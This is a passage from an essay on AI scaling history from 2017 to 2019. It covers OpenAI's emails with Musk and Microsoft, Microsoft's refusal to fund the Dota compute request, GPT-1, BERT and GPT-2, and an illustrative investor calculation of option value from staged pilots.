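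*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, reproduces two emails from January 31, 2018 that continue the argument. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, told Musk that the laboratory needed custom chips and a massive data centre, and that self-play gave it a "credible path" to AGI. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote that he strongly suspected compute was necessary for AGI "and possibly even sufficient", because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and anyone could copy a new one as soon as it was published. Of all these statements, Karpathy's comes closest to the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks become generally intelligent mainly by being scaled up. But he didn't say which kind of model to scale, and he advised attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which he thought could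 have a working self-driving system to sell in two or three years.

Musk named the largest sums. In November 2015 he wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In December 2018 he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million in all and that other donors gave over $90 million. Musk was concerned with competition. He thought OpenAI had no chance of mattering unless it could match Google's resources, and he could have believed this without any view on how much a tenfold increase in compute would improve a model.

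### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI in these years and later co-founded Anthropic. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he still held a hypothesis he had formed in 2017 and set out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He compared it to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, accepts that his view has not changed since 2017, and lists compute and the quantity, quality and distribution of data among the factors he thinks matter.

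Amodei said that the document "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular". At the time, people were also scaling up robotics and game-playing systems, and some treated reasoning as a separate problem. He also recalled that GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, "had just come out" when he wrote it. GPT-1 came out in June 2018, so either he wrote the document after 2017 or he misremembered what else was happening. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he gave a third date, saying that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise the scaling hypothesis in 2019 and 2020.

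These accounts may be compatible, since a general hunch in 2017 could have become a measured law by 2020, but they are all recollections from years later. An analysis of computing trends that Amodei co-wrote in May 2018, after Microsoft had made its decision, is firmer evidence of what he thought.

### How the believers' other predictions turned out

Sutskever's two emails from the summer of 2017 contain several predictions with deadlines, so it is possible to check how reliable his confidence was.

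| Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A program masters one-against-one Dota | July 2017 | Beat top players in August 2017 |
| OpenAI solves "adversarial examples", small changes to an image that fool a network | August 2017 | Still unsolved |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates Chinese balls | December 2017 | In December 2018 Altman was still planning the demonstrations |
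| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed |
| AI proves a long-standing theorem and consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed by several years |
| Convincing chatbots exist, though none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Arguably met, as GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 |

Sutskever was nearly right about Dota, where he could watch the program improve every day, but much too optimistic about most of the rest. Several of his missed predictions came true later, which suggests he judged the direction of progress better than its timing. Investors care about both, because a laboratory that is right ten years too early may run out of money before its predictions come true. Karpathy's forecast for self-driving cars, which also relied on training large neural networks, was too early as well.

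People with equally good credentials were confident about other approaches. Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever and helped invent the standard training procedure for neural networks, told Axios in September 2017 that he was deeply suspicious of that procedure and that researchers should throw it away and start again. A month later he and two colleagues published a new design called capsule networks, which never replaced the standard ones. Two earlier projects that took other approaches did not produce general intelligence. Japan's government spent the ten years from 1982 building computers for logical reasoning in its Fifth Generation project, and in 1984 the American researcher Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write common sense into a computer by hand as a set of rules.

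It is hard to say how many laboratories were confident in their approach and failed, because nobody publishes their old emails. But if ten groups are each 90% sure that their own approach will be the one to succeed, at least nine of them are wrong. An outsider in 2017 therefore could not have treated Sutskever's confidence as strong evidence by itself.

His reasons deserve more weight than his confidence. Neural networks had been beating other methods in one field after another since 2012, usually by getting larger, and public measurements from Google and Baidu showed steady gains from more data and larger models. Those measurements supported the general belief that scale helps, but not any particular date for AGI or the choice of self-play as the way to reach it.

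### The request for $300 million

Microsoft had already given OpenAI one large discount. OpenAI first ran its experiments on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 Microsoft won the account by offering $60 million of computing on its own cloud, Azure, for the same $10 million over three years. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft justified the deal in an internal presentation as a way to take a prominent customer from Amazon, promote Azure's new GPU service and attract developers. Microsoft was paying for publicity, so nobody had to believe in AGI to approve the deal.

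PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes the later emails. OpenAI paid $0.24 per GPU hour, while the list price was $1.15. Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million over the three years, but OpenAI was using up its allowance in half that time.

In June 2017 Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for more computing power for the Dota project. Nadella agreed to provide more at a discount, according to a court document quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. On August 11 OpenAI's program beat professional players at the one-on-one game, and Nadella congratulated Altman. Altman replied by proposing "a big partnership on the next phase", the full five-on-five game. He wrote that it would lead to major breakthroughs but would need "something like $300M at Azure list prices", of which OpenAI could pay only a small part.

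If OpenAI had spent all of this on GPUs at $1.15 an hour, it would have bought about 260 million GPU-hours, enough to run nearly 30,000 GPUs continuously for a year. A month earlier, Sutskever had been asking for a cluster of 5,000 GPUs.

Jason Zander, a senior Azure executive, was initially open to the deal because he thought the attention that Altman and Musk attracted would help Azure. He was willing to go ahead if Microsoft broke even or if the loss was small enough to count as a marketing expense, but he did not want to "take a complete bath". A few days later, his team had worked out that Microsoft would lose about $150 million. Zander called that "a non-starter" and the numbers "huge even for Microsoft". Microsoft made more than $20 billion in profit that year, so it could have afforded the loss, but no one at Azure could point to a return from the deal.

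Altman then made a smaller proposal, in which OpenAI would work with Microsoft's Xbox division and share its technology and intellectual property in return for more support for the Dota research. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to pay for the additional $35–50 million of Azure credits OpenAI wanted. By January 2018, Brett Tanzer, who handled the account, had told Altman he was struggling to find anyone inside Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal.

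### Why Microsoft's executives said no

On January 10, 2018, Nadella was undecided and asked his colleagues for their opinions. Musk was telling everyone that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough, and Nadella thought it was "clearly" working at a level that neither Microsoft nor its other partners had reached. But Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from the research. He wrote that he couldn't tell what OpenAI was researching or how it would help Microsoft get ahead, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026).

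Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", but he objected more strongly on commercial grounds. OpenAI was treating Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", and the partnership had brought little publicity. Scott listed several circumstances that would change his mind but thought none of them likely. However, he noticed that OpenAI was gaining credibility among AI researchers very quickly.

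Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, agreed that the deal made no financial sense. He had visited OpenAI about a year before and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. He described "two main streams" of work there, games such as Dota 2 and robots that learn by observation, but did not mention language.

Eric Horvitz, a leading Microsoft researcher, objected to the project's purpose. He suspected that the Dota work came from "a need to show how AI can crush humans", since Musk wanted the public to worry about AI. He had suggested to Brockman that they collaborate on AI that extends human abilities, and found him friendly but not very interested. The purpose also mattered to Microsoft's marketing staff, who had understood from Nadella's earlier guidance that the company did not want to promote machines beating humans.

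The main argument for paying was that OpenAI might otherwise move to Amazon. Scott worried that it would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Azure in public. Zander saw a more serious danger, that OpenAI would then "land with some big new innovation" that a competitor would share. He argued that before walking away, Microsoft had to be convinced that OpenAI would produce no intellectual property valuable to its cloud partner. His argument comes closer than anything else in the thread to what eventually made the partnership valuable. He could make it without predicting language models, because it required only that an unexpected innovation couldn't be ruled out.

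Microsoft declined anyway, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud. Scott and Shum were right that no breakthrough in AGI was imminent in January 2018. Musk, if Nadella reported him correctly, was wrong to say that one was. Press coverage in 2026 made the executives look shortsighted by presenting their emails alongside ChatGPT and Microsoft's later multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

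The thread is evidence of what these executives told each other, but it may leave out a good deal. GeekWire notes that the exhibits filed before the trial were a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims. Those claims concern OpenAI's nonprofit status, so Musk's lawyers had no obvious reason to hide a memo about language models, but also no reason to look for one. Anything the executives discussed by phone is also missing.

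### The money was for Dota

Altman had asked Microsoft for money to train a team of AI Dota players, though in hindsight the request can look like a chance to fund ChatGPT's predecessors. The later compromise was also for Dota, with some benefits for Xbox. Even an executive who accepted that scale works would still have had to ask what Microsoft could sell, since few customers would buy a program that plays one game extremely well.

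OpenAI was already experimenting with language. In April 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever had published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which they trained an LSTM to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of the network's internal values turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews. This was a small early success for training on unlabelled text, and the training took a month on four GPUs. Sutskever did not mention it in the published parts of his updates to Musk that summer.

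A stronger defence of the proposal is that Microsoft would have been supporting a team that later changed direction. The Dota project also taught OpenAI how to run very large experiments. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported that the Dota program's rapid improvement was making people there worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. But a team's unknown future projects are much harder to value than a stated plan. When Microsoft did invest $1 billion in 2019, Nadella's reason was OpenAI's work on language models, a reason he could not have given in January 2018.

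### What became visible later in 2018

Three publications changed the evidence within nine months of the refusal. The first was *AI and Compute*, which Amodei and Danny Hernandez published on OpenAI's website in May. They estimated the compute behind well-known AI results since 2012 and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months, growing more than 300,000-fold. The largest run on their chart trained AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go.

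An observer could conclude from the chart that leading laboratories thought compute was worth buying in rapidly growing amounts. The chart did not measure what they gained from it, and because it covered famous results, it could not show expensive experiments that had failed. A sceptic could also argue from it, with good reason, that the trend would become too expensive. Doubling every three and a half months means growing about elevenfold a year, so if the price of compute had stayed the same, a laboratory that spent $1 million on a training run in 2018 would have had to spend over $1 billion in 2021 to keep up. Amodei and Hernandez recognised that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it could continue for some years.

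In June, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a Transformer with 117 million parameters to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it briefly on labelled examples of each task. It beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks, including a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, where it improved the record by 8.9 percentage points. When they trained the same network only on the labelled examples, its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

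This met the test Sutskever had set in 2015, since learning from unlabelled text clearly improved performance on other tasks. It was a better reason to invest in language models than anything in the emails to Microsoft. It was not yet evidence about scale, because the team trained only one size of model, which was smaller than some Google had trained for its 2016 language-modelling paper. The paper's one hint of what was coming was that the model's performance on several tasks, tested without any labelled examples, rose steadily as it trained on more text.

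GPT-1 was cheap, too. Training took a month on eight GPUs, or about 5,800 GPU-hours. At the list price of $1.15 per GPU-hour in the Microsoft emails, that would cost less than $7,000, though newer chips cost more per hour. Altman had asked for more than 40,000 times as much for Dota. In 2018, an investor curious about language models could have paid for many experiments with far less money than Microsoft refused to spend.

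In October Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google published *BERT*. Their model also learned from unlabelled text, but it filled in missing words using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-1 used only the words before. They built one version about as large as GPT-1 and another three times as large, with 340 million parameters. On a standard collection of language tasks, GPT-1 scored about 75, the smaller BERT about 80 and the larger one about 82. Accuracy also rose with size on all four tasks where they compared models of different sizes, including a task with only 3,600 labelled examples. Many researchers would have expected a large model to memorise so few examples and do badly on new ones.

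BERT therefore gave direct evidence that larger language models do better on useful tasks, at least up to 340 million parameters. But tripling the model's size raised scores less than the new training method and additional text did together. BERT was also a different kind of model from the one that later succeeded. It was good at classifying text and finding answers in it, but it was not designed to write. An investor who followed the best results at the end of 2018 would probably have backed Google's approach over OpenAI's.

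OpenAI itself had not yet made language its top priority. On December 17, 2018, Altman sent Musk an update that covered a final Dota tournament first, then the robot hand, then language. He reported fast progress on language and hoped that within a year OpenAI could generate short stories and build "a good dialogue bot". He also said he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

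## What a careful investor in 2018 should have spent

By the end of 2018 a small language-model experiment cost a few thousand dollars, but nobody knew what a very large model would be worth. An investor deciding how much to spend had to estimate the chance that much larger models would become valuable, the share of that value the investor could keep, the cost of building them, how long the money would take to come back, and what it could earn elsewhere. Because all of these were guesses, a calculation can show which ones matter but not exactly how much the investor should have spent.

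### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that scaling up language models costs $500 million and has a 2% chance of earning the investor $10 billion. The expected payoff is $200 million. Committing the whole sum at once would therefore lose $300 million on average, so the investor should decline.

Now suppose the investor can first run a $5 million pilot to decide whether the large investment is worth making. The pilot always gives a positive result if large models would succeed, and it gives a false positive 10% of the time if they would fail. Out of 1,000 such projects, 20 would succeed and 980 would fail. The pilot would give a positive result for all 20 successes and 98 of the failures, so the chance of success after a positive result is 20 in 118, or about 17%. That raises the expected payoff to $1.69 billion, well above the $500 million cost of the large investment.

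| What happens | Chance | Investor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot is negative and the investor stops | 88.2% | −$5 million |
| The pilot is positive but large models fail | 9.8% | −$505 million |
| The pilot is positive and large models succeed | 2% | +$9,495 million |

The plan gains about $136 million on average, although the investor loses money 98% of the time. Judging the plan by its result is outcome bias, and anyone who does so will almost always call the plan a mistake.

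The plan makes money because the investor can stop after a bad result. Being able to decide later, with better information, has what economists call option value. Here that value is $141 million before subtracting the cost of the pilot, so an equally reliable pilot would be worth running even if it cost $100 million.

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives a similar example. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. An experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10% and its expected profit to $890. The experiment is worth running at any price below $89.

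All of this depends on the pilot being informative. Researchers were still debating years later whether small models can reveal what large ones will do. If small models can't, a positive result leaves the chance of success at 2%, so the pilot is worthless and the investor is right to stay out.

### Which estimate decides the answer

Let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the payoff to the investor, *C* the cost of the full project and *c* the cost of the pilot. Let *s* be the share of true successes that the pilot identifies and *f* its rate of false alarms. The expected gain from piloting first, and going ahead only after a positive result, is:

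$$p\,s\,V - \left[\,p\,s + (1-p)f\,\right]C - c$$

Changing one estimate at a time shows how wrong each could be before the investor should stay out.

| Estimate | In the example | Piloting first loses money if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2% | below 0.58% |
| Payoff to the investor | $10 billion | below $3.2 billion |
| Cost of the full project | $500 million | above $1.65 billion |
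| Cost of the pilot | $5 million | above $141 million |
| False alarms | 10% | above 38% |
| True successes identified | 100% | below 28% |

Believers and sceptics could disagree widely about the odds of success and still agree to run a pilot first. Anyone who put the odds between 0.58% and 5% should have funded a pilot instead of committing at once. Above 5%, committing at once would also have made money on average, but running a pilot first would have made more unless the investor was already about 99% sure of success or the pilot caused a costly delay.

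The quality of the pilot matters more. A positive result changes the decision only if it is at least 2.6 times as likely when large models would succeed as when they would fail. In the example it is ten times as likely. If it were only twice as likely, a positive result would raise the chance of success from 2% to 3.9%, still below the 5% needed to justify the full project, so the pilot would not be worth running even if it were free.

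By 2018, the Baidu experiments had already made it likely that a somewhat larger model would have a lower loss. A pilot that measured only loss would therefore probably have come out positive whether or not large models could do anything customers wanted. An investor would have learned more from a pilot that trained models of several sizes and tested each on useful tasks, including tasks for which it had no special training.

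The size and timing of the payoff could also change the decision. To an investor who can earn 15% a year elsewhere, $10 billion in five years is worth about $5 billion today. That lowers the expected gain from $136 million to $35 million, and a wait of more than about eight years would turn it into a loss. An investor who had to wait five years and could keep only half of the $10 billion should not have invested.

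One objection is that nobody can put sensible numbers into such a formula. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson criticised economists, including his younger self, for treating research as if the probabilities of its outcomes were known. In many real cases, he wrote, the people involved had not imagined what later happened. This applies to language models, since in 2018 there was no trend in few-shot learning to extrapolate. The objection is less damaging to a cheap pilot than to a large commitment, because an investor unsure whether the chance is 1% or 4% can still see that a pilot is worthwhile at either. But the investor also had to guess the size of the payoff, and in 2018 there was no product from which to estimate it.

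### Paying in stages

Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, routinely invest in stages. According to Kerr and colleagues, they tie each round of funding to a milestone, such as proof that the technology works or that customers will buy it, and stop investing if the results are bad.

Investing in stages would have suited language models because researchers can train them at almost any size. In the example, the investor could follow a positive result from the $5 million pilot with a $50 million pilot, also with a 10% false-alarm rate, before risking $500 million. After two positive results, the chance of success would be 67%. The expected gain would rise from $136 million to $174 million, despite the cost of the second pilot, because the investor would pay for a failed full project much less often.

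That improvement depends on the two pilots' errors being independent. If both measure only loss, and loss poorly predicts usefulness, the larger pilot will produce the same false positive as the smaller one and cost ten times as much.

Kerr and colleagues describe renewable energy as an industry in which small tests reveal too little, because engineers often have to build a plant at full scale to find out whether it works and what its power costs. Venture capitalists invested heavily in biofuels and solar power for a short time, lost money, and mostly withdrew. Software start-ups, by contrast, can often test a product with customers for a few thousand dollars. In 2018 language models looked like software because experiments were cheap. But if the most valuable abilities appeared only in very large models, an investor faced the same difficulty as with a power plant.

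Paying in stages also has drawbacks. Roth (2018) notes in *Flexibility Versus Agency* that a company that raises more of its money at the start can run a project more cheaply, although its backers give up the option of waiting. The plan also works only if the investor stops after a negative pilot. Kerr and colleagues write that large corporations find this difficult, partly because managers' careers depend on their projects. A firm that would go ahead anyway gains nothing from the pilot, and in the example its average loss is $305 million instead of $300 million.

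An investor could also run many cheap pilots on competing ideas. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended this to the US Air Force for cases where the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. All these conditions held for AI in 2018. If an investor found twenty independent ideas, each with the same odds and costs as in the example, piloting them all would cost $100 million and have an expected gain of about $2.7 billion. There would still be a 67% chance that none succeeded.

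### How much of the value an investor could have kept

The $10 billion in the example is the part of the value that goes to the investor. Appropriability is economists' term for the share of an investment's benefits that the investor can keep, and it is often low for research. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains that research produces information, which anyone who obtains it can reproduce at little or no cost. Patents only partly prevent this, because using a discovery in a product reveals something about it, and employees take what they know to other firms.

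AI research in 2018 fits this description closely. OpenAI built GPT-1 on Google's Transformer, and Google then built on GPT-1 to make BERT, which outperformed it, within about sixteen months. Each laboratory gave its competitor something valuable for free. Jones (2020) observed in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that, unlike drugs, trained models have no intellectual-property protection, so if many companies built large ones, competition could drive their profits towards zero. He doubted that this would matter much while so much human work was left to automate.

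OpenAI was also a nonprofit in early 2018, so it had no shares to sell. Someone certain that its approach would succeed could donate to it or start a competing company. Microsoft could have bargained for technology instead of shares, but the technology Altman offered came from the Dota project.

Selling the result of a pilot would have been difficult too. An investor with $5 million and a promising result would have needed someone else to supply the next $500 million. As Arrow pointed out, buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Kerr and colleagues explain that biotechnology companies get around this because the buyer can check the science and a patent protects the seller. A small company can run an experiment that raises a drug's chance of becoming a blockbuster from 0.1% to 5%, then sell the drug to a pharmaceutical firm. A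 buyer could easily have checked a small language-model laboratory's result, but the laboratory had no comparable patent.

Large technology companies were in a better position. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes Nelson's argument, from his 1959 paper on basic research, that a firm with a broad range of technologies can probably use a discovery whatever direction the research takes. Google could use a better language model in search, translation and advertising, and Microsoft could use one in its office software. Using their own discoveries would also let both companies avoid Arrow's problem of selling information.

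However, a dominant company may gain less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention partly replaces profits it already makes. Arrow proved a version of this for inventions that lower production costs. If the same reasoning holds for new products, Google had less to gain than a start-up from a chatbot that answered questions people would otherwise have typed into Google.

### Private and social returns

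A project can be a bad investment for every firm and still be good for society. The private return is what the investor gets, while the social return also includes what everyone else gets, such as competitors who copy the idea and customers who pay less than a product is worth to them. *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (San Francisco Fed, 1998) explains that benefits to other firms raise the social return to research without raising the private one.

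Suppose success would be worth $30 billion to society as a whole, and the investor could keep a tenth of it. With the other numbers as before, piloting first would lose the investor $4 million on average and gain society $536 million. Every firm that made this calculation would rightly decline, and society would lose a valuable project. (A full account would also subtract any harm that the models did to other people.)

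Arrow concluded that free markets invest too little in research, especially basic research, because it is risky and its benefits are hard for the investor to keep. His model also suggests that markets are biased against major inventions. An inventor can capture the whole benefit of a small cost reduction, but a large one also lowers prices, so customers get part of the benefit.

Akcigit and colleagues estimated from French firms' research spending between 2000 and 2006 that firms failed to capture 68% of the benefits that basic research brings to other industries. But they also found that firms did too much applied research, which aims at a specific need. *R&D is a Huge Externality* puts private research spending at $463 billion a year, against $138 billion from the public sector. So the general argument doesn't establish that scaling was underfunded. It applies to scaling only to the extent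 that large language models resembled basic research, which they largely did in 2018 because they had no particular product in view.

Arrow's remedy was for governments or other nonprofit bodies to pay for research. OpenAI was such a body. Its donors asked for no financial return, and its researchers were free to publish. If language models were underfunded in 2018, the profit motive can't fully explain it, because even OpenAI was putting more of its effort into Dota and robotics than into language models.

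### What rival bets returned

An investor who wanted to back AI in 2018 would probably have looked first at driverless cars. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* (2017) described a consensus that they would be in wide use within years rather than decades. The report also called investment in them "the leading edge" of AI development.

Electrek reported a count of more than 160 self-driving vehicle deals since 2014, worth nearly $80 billion. That total is misleading because more than half of it was Qualcomm's planned $47 billion purchase of the chipmaker NXP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* (2017). Qualcomm abandoned the purchase in 2018. Without it, about $30 billion remains, half of it from Intel's purchase of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

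General Motors bought the driverless-car company Cruise in 2016 for at least $1 billion (ABC News, *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise*). GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, predicted that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030 (Traffic Technology Today, *GM pulls the plug on Cruise robotaxi project*). GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion (Reuters, *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024), over thirty times what Altman had asked Microsoft for.

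The technology did eventually work. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* notes that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was then expanding its driverless taxi service to more American cities. GM was right that driverless taxis were possible, but it still lost its money. They took longer than it had expected, and a competitor was ahead.

IBM's Watson was closer in purpose to language models, since it answered questions asked in ordinary English. It became famous in 2011 by beating two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM then tried to build a medical business around it, and in 2015 and 2016 spent $3.6 billion on two health-data companies, Merge Healthcare and Truven. By 2017 MD Anderson, a Texas cancer hospital, had shelved a Watson project after spending about $62 million. In 2022 IBM sold much of the health business, reportedly for a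 little over $1 billion.

An investor in 2018 couldn't have known how Cruise would end, and a few famous disappointments aren't a representative sample. Kerr and colleagues had already published a broader base rate. Of the American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2009, about 55% closed at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but they produced about half of all returns. The example's $10 billion payoff is twenty times its $500 million cost, well above that fivefold threshold, so a starting estimate of 2% is not obviously too pessimistic.

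Experienced investors also had trouble predicting which companies would succeed. At one successful venture firm, the correlation between the partners' first scores for a company and its eventual return was only 0.1. An investor who felt sure in 2018 that language models were a better bet than driverless cars, or the reverse, should not have relied much on that feeling before running some tests.

### The case for spending more

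The best argument for spending more is that finding out was cheap. The whole Baidu study would have cost about $500,000 at the same list price that puts GPT-1's training below $7,000. Even GPT-3 was cheap compared with a $500 million project. Jones put it at $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for labour, while Axios' *Big companies widen lead in AI research* (2020) cited an estimate of more than $10 million for training. The writer Gwern called GPT-3 expensive by the standards of the field but cheap by those of business or government. No one in 2018 could have known these later figures, and the same training run would have cost more on 2018 chips. But the example allows for a pilot of up to $141 million.

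The cost would have been very small for the largest companies. Jones estimated in 2020 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development. $5 million is a little over two hours of that spending, or less than five hours if their budgets were half as large in 2018. Companies of this size also have little reason to avoid a project merely because it is risky. Arrow pointed out that a large corporation with many small research projects acts as its own insurance company, since its successes offset its failures.

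However, the people who control a large budget may not be willing to spend it. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later, in a comment on his own post, he called the post "shrill" and wrote that the people who controlled the budgets were much harder to convince than he had thought.

The possible payoff was also very uneven. In 1999 two venture firms each invested $12.5 million in Google, which was entering a crowded search engine market. By 2005 one of those stakes had grown to more than $4 billion, 320 times its cost. Kerr and colleagues also describe a partner at another firm who declined even to meet Google's founders. If success with language models might have been worth $100 billion to the investor instead of $10 billion, piloting first would have been worthwhile even with a 1 in 1,800 chance of success.

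An investor should be cautious about that last calculation, because the backers of almost any project, including Cyc and capsule networks, could have justified their funding by naming a large enough payoff. A large possible payoff is a good reason to fund cheap experiments on many ideas, but not to spend $500 million on any one of them before the experiments are done.

On these numbers, Google or Microsoft should have spent at least a few million dollars in 2018 on training language models of increasing size and testing what they could do. Both could afford it and had products that could use a good result. The case is weaker for an outside investor, who had no shares to buy and no clear way to profit from a discovery that others could copy.

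OpenAI didn't need an investor for this. In the summer of 2017 it had 600 GPUs, which in about a month could have supplied as much GPU time as the whole Baidu study used. A series of larger models that steadily improved at useful tasks would have been a much better reason to ask Microsoft for tens of millions of dollars than a program that played Dota.

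## 2019 to early 2020: GPT-2, scaling laws and Microsoft's first billion

In February 2019 OpenAI published an experiment in which it trained four language models of increasing size, the largest being GPT-2, and tested them on tasks they had not been specifically trained for. This kind of experiment would have been the most useful to an investor in 2018. By the spring of 2020 Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, two research groups had published formulas for predicting a model's loss from its size and data, and several companies had trained models larger than GPT-2.

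### GPT-2

The four models in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) had 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Like GPT-1, they were Transformers that learned to predict the next token, but they learned from web pages instead of books. To avoid junk, the team used only pages linked from Reddit posts that other users had rated well, which left about 8 million documents.

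The team expected that a model good enough at predicting web text would also learn other tasks. For example, some English pages quote a French sentence and then translate it, so a model that predicts those pages well must have learned a little translation. The team tested this by giving the models tasks with no further training, which researchers call zero-shot testing. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue.

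| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% right | 59.2%, previous best |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.7% right | 7 points above the previous best |
| Questions about a passage | 55 out of 100 | about 89 for people |
| Translating French to English | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5, best system trained without paired translations |
| Summarising news | 21.4 out of 100 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
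| Trivia questions | 4.1% right | 30–50% for systems that look up documents |

GPT-2 predicted text well but did poorly at most tasks a customer might have paid for. Radford and colleagues wrote that its zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" in practice. But its translation score surprised them, because they had tried to remove all foreign-language pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

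Scores generally rose with size. From smallest to largest, the four models scored 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2% on LAMBADA, and the smallest did no better than 1% on trivia. These were among the first measurements of how zero-shot ability changes with scale. All four models were still improving when training stopped, so an optimist could expect a larger model to do better. A sceptic could reply that doubling the size had added about six points on LAMBADA between the two smallest models but only three between the two largest, and that a model could write much better summaries than GPT-2 without writing any good enough to sell.

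### Sutton's argument from history

A month later, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that rely on computation had outperformed those built on human expertise "by a large margin". Sutton wrote that researchers tend to plan as if the available computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of chess or speech into their programs. This helps at first, but computing gets cheaper so quickly that, in slightly more time than a typical project takes, a simpler method using far more computation overtakes these programs. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

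This argument draws on past cases and contains no measurements of language models or estimate of how much to spend or when. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He objected that human ingenuity still mattered, since people had designed the networks behind the success in computer vision to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture.

Another limitation for an investor is that the essay bases its case for scale on the falling price of computation, which is also a reason to wait. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million in 2019 costs $25 million in 2023. Spending early makes sense only if being first is worth the extra $75 million, and Microsoft soon had reason to worry about being late.

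### Why Microsoft changed its mind

On July 22, 2019, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, about eighteen months after Microsoft executives had argued against paying for the Dota project. OpenAI had already set up a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit, which let investors buy a stake with a limit on their return.

The best record of Microsoft's reasoning is an email chain from June 12, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been "highly dismissive" of AI laboratories while they competed to build game-playing systems. He now called that a mistake, because they had used the infrastructure they built for games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

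Scott cited BERT as evidence. Google had published the design, but Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy of the larger version because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Meanwhile, Google had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Google Search's question answering had jumped by ten percentage points on one measure Microsoft tracked. Scott judged that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal.

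Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment. According to GeekWire, they warned in a memo that building a comparable programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". Scott also wanted a customer whose heavy use of Azure would show what hardware Microsoft needed to build. Gates disagreed and, in Nadella's account, wanted "us to just do our own". Nadella testified years later, GeekWire reports, that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they found its work on Transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches.

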